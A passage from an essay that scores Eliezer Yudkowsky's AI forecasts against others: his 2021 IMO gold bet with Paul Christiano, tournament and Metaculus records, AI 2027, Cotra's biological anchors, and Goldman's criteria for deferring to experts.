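They finally found a measurable disagreement in November 2021, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this annual contest, high-school students from around the world try to solve three problems in four and a half hours on each of two days. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

Some researchers proposed a "grand challenge" of building an AI that could win a gold medal. Yudkowsky put the probability of this happening by the end of 2025 at "at least 16%" and said he would have to look into it before saying how much more. He then noticed that the challenge required the developers to publish their program before the contest. He thought such practical obstacles could make a forecast wrong even if the technology existed, so he restated his forecast as more than 16% for the technical capability.

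Christiano at first ruled out an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. He changed his mind within the week, after looking at past problems and at how many points a gold medal required. In his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave 8% for a gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem. He had raised his estimate for gold because four full solutions are sometimes enough, and some types of problem, such as geometry, are much easier for machines than for people. With four contests, an AI might also get a lucky set of problems. Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest problem.

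A former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition thought Christiano's two figures were too close together. The commenter pointed out that in 2015, a specialised program might have scored 35 points by solving five problems of types that suited it, even with no chance of solving the sixth, which was in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). An AI could therefore win gold even if Christiano was right about the hardest problems.

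The two men had also used different deadlines. Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had spoken of an AI built before the contest in July. This led to a long argument on Manifold, where traders were betting on the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One trader thought the market should count a new model that won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another said such a model would not meet the condition that the AI be built before the contest. Christiano answered that he would judge only by the 2025 contest, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

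Shortly before the contest, Christiano set out rules on the Manifold page. The AI had to exist by 15 July and keep to the contestants' time limit, and partly correct answers wouldn't count. It could write many candidate proofs and choose one to submit, but a company couldn't make a hundred separate attempts and report the best. He would have given 10% instead of 8% if developers had been allowed until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems. Christiano said it wouldn't be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on that basis, but it would mean that they hadn't been predicting the same event.

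### What happened in July 2025

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on AI in mathematics, reports that DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold. OpenAI also scored 35 in 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that both companies' models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, and that 35 was the lowest score that earned gold. The models worked under the same time limits as the students. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, and OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own.

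The result surprised even people who had followed the subject closely. On 12 July, days before the contest, the probability of gold on Manifold was still 45%. Christiano had written in his rules that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 was already near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

Mowshowitz thought the bet's outcome was "not super clear cut", because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. But Christiano forecast the gold separately, and he was on the wrong side of 50% about it. He was on the right side about the hardest problem, but he can't gain on Yudkowsky there, since Yudkowsky made no forecast about it. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano's 4% would have scored only about 0.06 bits better.

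The mathematician Terence Tao warned more generally that a team's result can depend heavily on how much time and help it gives its AI, whether it picks the best of many attempts, and whether it reports its failures. He declined to comment on any result from a company that hadn't disclosed its methods beforehand. This is a good reason to be cautious when comparing the two companies' models with each other or with the students. It matters less for the bet, because Christiano had already ruled out the worst of these practices and had said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and Google's official score would be enough in any case.

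On whether the bet was publicly settled, a commenter under Christiano's post reported that the Manifold market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Only one of the two men had to acknowledge the result for the market to resolve that way. Before the contest, Yudkowsky had written on Manifold that he expected them to work out how the bet had settled and hoped they would write it up. The commenter mentioned only Christiano's confirmation, but Christiano had lost, so his concession is enough to establish the outcome without a statement from Yudkowsky.

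The timing involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. More than 15% of the contestants solved the third problem, a higher share than for any third problem in the previous ten years. If it had been harder, both models might have missed gold by a few points, in which case Yudkowsky would have lost. AI went on to prove much harder theorems, so it would presumably have won gold soon afterwards, but after Christiano's deadline.

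### How much the result is worth

After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability of an AI winning gold as exactly 16%. This was twice Christiano's own 8%, so Yudkowsky gained log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit when an AI won gold. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. On this calculation alone, someone who began with even odds on which of them was the better forecaster should now favor Yudkowsky 2 to 1.

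Yudkowsky could have gained more by naming a higher number. Christiano invited him to do so, saying that Christiano should then get more credit if the forecast failed. The table shows what Yudkowsky would have gained or lost against Christiano's 8%.

| Yudkowsky's stated probability | Bits gained if an AI won gold | Bits lost if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 0.88 |

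If his real belief was 30%, leaving it at "at least 16%" cost him nearly a bit of credit.

A single result says little about which man would do better over many such questions. Suppose 16% was the correct probability. Yudkowsky would then gain a bit 16% of the time and lose 0.13 bits 84% of the time, for an average of

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits per bet.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. At 0.05 bits per bet, reaching those odds would take nearly 90 similar, independent bets. Even then, Christiano would have about a one in six chance of being ahead, because the total depends on a small number of wins. The two men would need far fewer bets if they disagreed more sharply on each one.

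Christiano warned against making much of the result. He had first written that if Yudkowsky won, people who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable. Christiano moved his estimate to a footnote and said it would be fine for people not to change their views much either way, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. The bet compared a few hours of thinking by each of them, while people really wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He considered it a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little to do with whether progress is gradual, because companies had invested so little in proving theorems that a jump was consistent with both views.

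He expected to learn more about AI than about Yudkowsky. Before the result, he said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which is also a one-bit update. He added that he would update somewhat less if no AI solved the hardest problems.

They had chosen the question by going through many topics and keeping the one where their numbers differed. Christiano later said that he had probably overestimated how hard the problems were because he knew the contest well (he had been at the IMO in 2008), and that Yudkowsky had picked the one of Christiano's claims he most disagreed with. It was fair for Yudkowsky to look for his opponent's weakest forecast, but this makes the result weaker evidence of how he would do on questions chosen by someone else.

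Both men also thought a gold unlikely. Yudkowsky's Brier score on the question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, while an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. Other people had been much closer. Under Christiano's post in 2022, one reader gave 30%, and another said that most people who worked in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano agreed that this made him uneasy about the bet. A trader reported pushing the new Manifold market down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% scores 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky's 16%, a larger gap than the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

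That early market was small and used play money, so its price may not have reflected much thought. Other forecasters were more doubtful. Mowshowitz reproduces median forecasts for the first AI gold that moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, and superforecasters gave the gold even lower odds than Christiano did. Yudkowsky was right to think Christiano's number was too low, but some forecasters gave higher odds than Yudkowsky and others gave lower.

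### Dates that others read into his remarks

Most of what people believe about Yudkowsky's timeline comes from remarks without a number. Two Facebook posts from 2016 show how he reacted to AlphaGo at the time. On 27 January, when DeepMind announced it, he wrote that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained, unlike a computer's victory at chess or robotic cars. This supports his later claim that he changed his mind in 2016, although he gave no date for AGI. In a later post that year, he said that AlphaGo's existence was "still blowing my mind". It had therefore surprised him too, five years before he used it as an example of what surprises other people. He can still claim to have reacted quickly, but that is a different skill from predicting it.

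His memory of the forecasts made at the time was less reliable. In 2021 he recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and said he hadn't disagreed. Another LessWrong user looked up the numbers and found that the day before the match, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open had given AlphaGo 65% and Metaculus 64%. AlphaGo won, so if Yudkowsky really thought its chance was 20%, he lost 1.7 bits relative to Good Judgment Open, more than he later gained from the Olympiad. But nobody wrote his number down in 2016, so it shouldn't count against him.

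The phrase "well before 2050", from his December 2021 essay, commits him to at least a 50% chance of AGI by some year clearly earlier than 2050. That year could be 2030 or 2042. The phrase also leaves up to half of the probability for later dates, so he could be well calibrated even if AGI had not arrived by 2060.

Around the same time, he told Christiano it was possible that a final descent towards disaster would begin in 2022 and be over by 2024. He explained that remarks like this express ignorance, and that he says something wouldn't surprise him when other people insist it can't happen so soon. Such a remark still implies some probability. If he meant 10%, the world's survival through 2024 left his score about 0.15 bits worse than that of someone who had ruled the disaster out, and if he meant 1%, the difference was almost zero.

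The best-known hint is from December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Yudkowsky guessed that enlarging ChatGPT would not be enough to reach AGI, and that AGI would take surprisingly long. He added that parents conceiving then might have "a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". A child conceived that month would turn five around September 2028, so those who take "a fair chance" to mean about 50% put his median for human extinction in late 2028.

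That reading depends heavily on what he meant by "fair chance", a phrase the Joint Chiefs used for 30% before the Bay of Pigs. If Yudkowsky also meant 30%, he was giving extinction by then a 70% chance. If he meant 70%, the chance of extinction was only 30%, and his median was later than 2028. He also began by saying that he was pouring cold water on the excitement about AI, so he may have been mocking other people's expectations as much as stating his own. The remark still seems to commit him to a substantial chance of extinction before the end of 2028. If humanity survives to 2029, it will be reasonable to count this against him, though nobody can say by how much.

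He was no more definite in 2023. In March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for advice to young people, he told them not to expect a long life. In a TED talk that July, he said that nobody knew how to calculate when AI would become smarter than humanity. His "wild guess" was that it would take zero to two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He was forecasting the number of discoveries needed, and researchers could argue for years over whether a given advance counted.

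One user on the Effective Altruism Forum combined several of these remarks and wrote that Yudkowsky gave a 99.5% chance of human extinction from AGI "well before 2050" unless governments stopped the research. Yudkowsky had not made that forecast. It would require him to be at least 99.5% sure that AGI would arrive by then, but his 2021 remark was about a median and implied only about 50%.

The same user had a better argument about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Another participant had defended the book by saying that its main claim was about what would happen if anyone built superhuman AI, and that it hardly mattered whether this took five years or fifty. The user replied that Yudkowsky and Soares were calling for a worldwide halt to the research, and wouldn't do so if they thought there was almost no chance of AGI in the next few decades. That is a reasonable inference, but the probability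 that would justify a halt depends on how bad the outcome would be. For someone who expects AGI to kill everyone, even a 10% chance that it arrives within twenty years could be enough.

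## How accurate were the forecasters who published numbers?

Yudkowsky thought Metaculus forecasters and Open Philanthropy expected AGI too late. Nobody can fully score an AGI date before AGI arrives, but people who published numbers also forecast many nearer events, such as benchmark scores, prices and company revenues. Well over a hundred of those questions have resolved. Most of these forecasters expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did. They were better at predicting AI's effects on the economy, and one well-known scenario predicted events earlier than they happened.

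### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

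By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
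| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' lead on these four questions adds up to 6 bits, or odds of about 64 to 1 in their favour if the questions were independent. But anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done better on all four. Treating them as a single question and averaging gives a lead of 1.5 bits, or nearly 3 to 1.

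Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts in each field expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

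Individual participants did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The groups' median forecasts were much more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but even they didn't clearly beat the algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result still gives some support to Christiano, who liked to forecast by extending trends.

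The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, hoping to learn whose long-term estimates to trust. Every correlation was close to zero. The superforecasters were less worried about AI than the experts, but their short-range accuracy is no reason to prefer their view. The experts' better result on AI doesn't support Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom either. The accuracy scores also mixed AI with subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from them whether the people who were right about AI in particular were more afraid of it.

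### What did superforecasters say about the Olympiad?

In the December 2025 thread about Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky wrote that superforecasters had given AI a 1% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. Another commenter found in the tournament's full report that the superforecasters' 5th percentile for the first gold was 2025, which implies a chance of at least 5%. The institute's own figure is 2.3%. The figures may differ because tournament participants forecast the year of the first gold, so anyone who wants a probability for July 2025 has to estimate it from the early end of a distribution.

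Yudkowsky's credit depends heavily on which figure is used for the superforecasters. His 16% forecast scored 1.7 bits better than theirs if they gave 5%, 2.8 bits better if they gave 2.3%, and 4 bits better if they gave 1%. Each of these margins is larger than the one bit he gained on Christiano. The superforecasters also had almost a year's more evidence than he did.

Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters had been influenced by what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. The participant replied that the superforecasters had expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's own staff. Cotra's 2020 report had predicted that someone would spend $1 billion on training a single model in 2025. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that in 2022 the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. They also expected spending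 to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while the research group Epoch AI used 34% to 91%. Spending doubles in nearly seven years at 11% annual growth and in about 13 months at 91%.

Yudkowsky answered that people can also please a funder by disagreeing with it in a way it finds comfortable. He said that Open Philanthropy had held a contest for essays that challenged its views and had given all the money to critics who argued for later dates and lower risk. His account could be true, but it makes his suspicion very hard to test, because he could now explain both agreement and disagreement with the funder as attempts to please it. The participant offered the simpler explanation that most people, including superforecasters, badly underestimated AI progress in the 2020s.

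### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus forecasters had a more mixed record when Yudkowsky criticised them. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, from July 2021, found weak and inconclusive evidence that they had expected AI to progress faster than it did. That was nine months before his remark about "excruciatingly predictable" updates. Many AI questions were also overdue for resolution, and they could have changed the result in either direction. Someone who had written a lot of them promised to resolve up to 40 within weeks, but hadn't done so 18 months later.

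In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined a set of questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had resolved. The forecasters had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so there was no bias overall. But some of the questions about computing had little to do with progress in AI. The biggest misses came from sudden rises in the price of graphics chips, which Prieto blamed on the pandemic and cryptocurrency mining.

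On average, these forecasts scored 0.7 bits better than a flat distribution over the possible answers, compared with 2.17 bits for all questions of this type on Metaculus. This means the forecasters typically put about 1.6 times as much probability near the right answer as a flat distribution would, compared with 4.5 times for all questions of this type. A Metaculus researcher objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site and made them harder.

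Metaculus staff published their own analysis of 152 AI questions in 2023, after a critic called the site's performance on yes-or-no questions "near chance". The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 such questions. A calibrated forecaster would get about the same score by always putting 71% on one answer, so this is only modestly better than guessing. A version that gave more weight to people with good past scores did better, at 0.182. The staff calculated that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. On questions about quantities and dates, the community's error was a little over half that of a flat distribution.

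Metaculus forecasters therefore knew something about AI, though less than they knew about most subjects. Yudkowsky's complaint best fits their forecasts of benchmark scores. Prieto was about 80% confident that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks up to 2023, but expected that some had since learned from it.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who followed AI closely were more accurate about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked in AI or had studied it. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their views were therefore closer to Yudkowsky's than those of most forecasters are, but they did publish numerical forecasts.

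Todd, who writes about AI and makes forecasts himself, reviewed a broader set of forecasts in October 2026. Many came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The table combines results from both reviews.

| Question | Typical forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
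| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% | Epoch AI |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
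| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | passed in April 2026 | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

The 80% time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task that the best AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how many hours the task would take an expert.

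Respondents to the Epoch AI survey forecast AI progress fairly well a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but they expected too much progress on SWE-bench. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. As in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy didn't show who was right about the longer term.

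The LEAP panel did worse. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group who expected too much, and Todd thought a reader could have done well by assuming that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

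Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. He expected AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow partway back to the older trend, and he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can be a sign that a large one is coming.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The proof of another Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem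 by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The date of Todd's review explains part of his result. By October 2026, events could have shown that a forecast for the end of the year was too low, but not yet that it was too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. Counting only events that have already happened makes early forecasters look better, as the simulation of product failures showed. But this bias doesn't explain the results for the end of 2025 or the 28-year error in a forecast about mathematics.

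The forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd found that they were right. Someone who underestimated what AI could do may therefore still have been right about how soon it would change most people's work.

### AI 2027 and its authors' later forecasts

*AI 2027*, the scenario whose title Yudkowsky disliked, erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. They published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029.

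The errors differed a lot by subject. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Todd points out that the revenue gap was much larger by September 2026, when the scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

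Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the grade depends on choices they made. Their 65% is an average over categories of prediction, and averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. The original graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model should have shown. They published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so readers can calculate a grade using different choices.

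By July, newer data had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it between 70% and 90%. The authors' median forecasts were later than the dates in the scenario, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean that those forecasts were too early.

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the dates in their more recent forecasts were too late. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They moved their date for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, and now gave a 35% to 65% chance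 that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

This forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But the forecast comes with a definition, a date and a range of probabilities, so people will be able to score it in January 2028.

### Was Yudkowsky right about Cotra's report?

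Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's 2020 report in more detail than any other forecast. Cotra started from the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, about 10²³ operations. She then estimated how much it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based this estimate on several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One used the computation in a human brain, and another used all the computation that animal brains had performed over the course of evolution. She weighted and combined the anchors, then estimated when developers could afford that much computation as budgets grew, chips became cheaper and training methods improved.

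Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which he wrote largely as a dialogue with an imaginary Open Philanthropy. His main objection was that AI would use computation very differently from a brain or evolution. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing amounts of computation was no more useful. He also pointed out that forecasters had for decades been putting AGI about thirty years away, and that Cotra's report did the same.

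His second objection was that researchers keep finding methods that need less computation, so an estimate based on today's methods will predictably be too high. The imaginary Open Philanthropy replied that an estimate can't be a predictable overestimate if it gives almost no information about when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky admitted that there was "some justice to that" and split his claim in two. He said that her method was uninformative and, separately, that his own model led him to think her dates "happen to be too long".

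Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra's report was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. Its main error was about algorithmic progress, the improvement in how efficiently developers use computation. Cotra assumed that efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, but it grew by about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and reduced its estimate, though she warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

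Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective computation (the amount available multiplied by the efficiency of its use) grew 10.7-fold each year instead of 3.6-fold. If developers needed 10¹² times as much effective computation as in 2020, the time required would be

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years at Cotra's rate,
12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years at the actual rate.

That moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. This calculation is much simpler than Cotra's model, but a later version of her model gave 2030 when another researcher put in the measured rates.

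Yudkowsky can claim some credit here. When his imaginary opponent in the essay mentions the assumption about algorithmic progress, he answers that he had been wondering which adjustable number had made the model's thirty-year estimate possible. That assumption turned out to be the most wrong. His broader argument, that people would find cheaper ways to build AI than Cotra imagined, also pointed in the right direction.

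His explanation of how this would happen has held up less well. He expected researchers to reach AGI by a different route, particularly if it took until 2040. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judged that no such change had happened by 2026 and that progress had mostly come from using more computation and using it more efficiently, as Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky also suspected that simply enlarging the GPT design would produce something like GPT-4 and "not much better". AI is now far better than GPT-4, but developers have also added new kinds of training and let models reason for longer before answering. Yudkowsky could say that these additions were the change he expected, which would be hard to disprove because he never specified what would count as one.

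He had also argued that people looking back from 2040 could always find some trend that events had followed. This is a good warning about hindsight, but it applies less to Cotra, who named her trends in 2020.

In the December 2025 thread, Kokotajlo recalled that years before, he had replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people didn't admit that their intuition came first, if they could get 2030 as easily as 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Yudkowsky's suspicion is reasonable, since anyone can adjust a model until it gives the answer they like. But the spreadsheet let Kokotajlo and Cotra find out which inputs they disagreed about, and researchers later measured one of the most important. Yudkowsky offered no comparable number for his own date.

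None of this proves that 2030 is correct. Alexander liked the corrected model partly because it matched what most people in the field now expect, and they could all be wrong.

Cotra has repeatedly changed her forecast. By 2022 her median was about 2040, and it has since moved earlier. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete half of all software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that this already looked much too low, because a model released in February had reached about 12 hours. She now expected more than 100 hours. She had underestimated progress, as she had in 2020, but this time she could say by how much. Although her long-range forecast was poor, she did very well over a single year, placing third of the 421 people in the survey about 2025.

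Cotra's forecast wasn't especially late compared with others published at the time. Early in 2020, Metaculus's date for weakly general AI was about the same as hers, and its date on the stricter question was later. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, and experts gave 9%. If Open Philanthropy based its funding on Cotra's dates, it was using numbers that now look poor, but few people had published better ones.

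### The right direction and the size of the lead

Yudkowsky was right about the direction of most of these errors. The tournament participants, the LEAP panel and the researchers who answered the mathematics survey all underestimated what AI would soon be able to do. Cotra's 2020 median will probably turn out to be too late as well, if current forecasts are even roughly correct.

Cotra's forecast of 2052 could still prove closer than Yudkowsky's, as a participant in the December 2025 thread argued. If his remark about kindergarten meant late 2028, the halfway point between their dates is about 2040, and she will have been closer if AI transforms the world after that. This seems less likely now than when the participant wrote, because AI has improved so quickly since then. But Cotra's definition requires AI that could make the economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, and AI has so far had little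 visible effect on growth. The comparison is also rough, since she was forecasting an economic change and he was talking about the end of the world.

Someone can also be right that AGI will arrive before another forecaster's date and still have predicted a less accurate date themselves. As a teenager, Yudkowsky sprayed "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. If AGI arrives in 2032, that date will have been off by 27 years, and Cotra's by 20.

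We would need Yudkowsky's probabilities to measure any lead he had. Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031. If it arrives by then, he would outscore her by 0.6 bits if he had given it 15%, or by 2.6 bits if he had given it 60%. If it doesn't, the 60% forecast would score 1.2 bits worse than hers. Both probabilities fit a median "well before 2050", so we can't tell from his published remarks whether he was slightly or far ahead of her.

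Yudkowsky has said that the right answer in 2021 was "I don't know". One way to turn that answer into a forecast is to spread the probability evenly over the hundred years from 2022. This gives a 10% chance by the end of 2031, the same as Cotra's.

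## Should people defer to a thinker who has no scored record?

Even without scored forecasts from Yudkowsky, people have to decide how much his opinion should count. Few have time to learn how developers train AI and check his arguments. Someone who becomes more worried because Yudkowsky is worried, rather than because of his arguments, is deferring to him. This can be reasonable, since most people's beliefs about medicine or astronomy rest on the same kind of trust.

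### How can an outsider judge an expert?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman, a philosopher, listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
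- their past success

A novice often can't check an expert's premises or judge how well they support the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thought this was some evidence of who knew more, though he warned that a quick, polished answer may only reflect practice at debating. Yudkowsky has given readers a lot of this evidence by arguing with Hanson and Christiano in public and at length, but well-informed readers of the debate with Hanson still disagree about who did better.

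Counting the experts on each side is less useful than it looks. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X believes a claim and Y then agrees, their two beliefs together multiply the odds that the claim is true by

[P(X believes | true) / P(X believes | false)] × [P(Y believes | X believes, true) / P(Y believes | X believes, false)].

A follower who simply copies a guru is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose the guru is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. His belief doubles the odds that the claim is true, and a thousand such followers don't change the odds further. If an independent thinker of the same quality also believed the claim, the odds would double again. If someone listened to the guru's reasons, and agreed 90% of the time when he was right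 and 60% of the time when he was wrong, that person's agreement would multiply the odds by 1.5.

The number of LessWrong users who share Yudkowsky's fears is weak evidence that he is right until we know how they came to share them. Christiano has often disagreed with Yudkowsky, so it is much stronger evidence when he agrees.

Yudkowsky has no university degree, so credentials give people no reason to defer to him, although researchers who have them share many of his concerns. People on both sides of the debate have interests that could bias them. Goldman cited a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People who work for AI companies have a financial reason to believe that AI is safe enough to build, and Yudkowsky has a reason to believe that warning about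 AI was necessary because he has spent his career doing it.

Goldman thought past success might be the novice's best evidence. His example was a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't judge this today, but anyone in Santa Fe then can check it by looking up. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something about it.

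Goldman called this a "track record", and he didn't require scored forecasts or even probabilities. His standard is easier to meet than Jotto999's four requirements, but the expert still has to say something in advance that a guesser would be unlikely to get right. Predicting the date and place of an eclipse would easily qualify, unlike saying that something will happen "sooner than people think". Goldman admitted that novices can only occasionally find out how experts have done in the past. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's old predictions.

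### Are famous experts more accurate?

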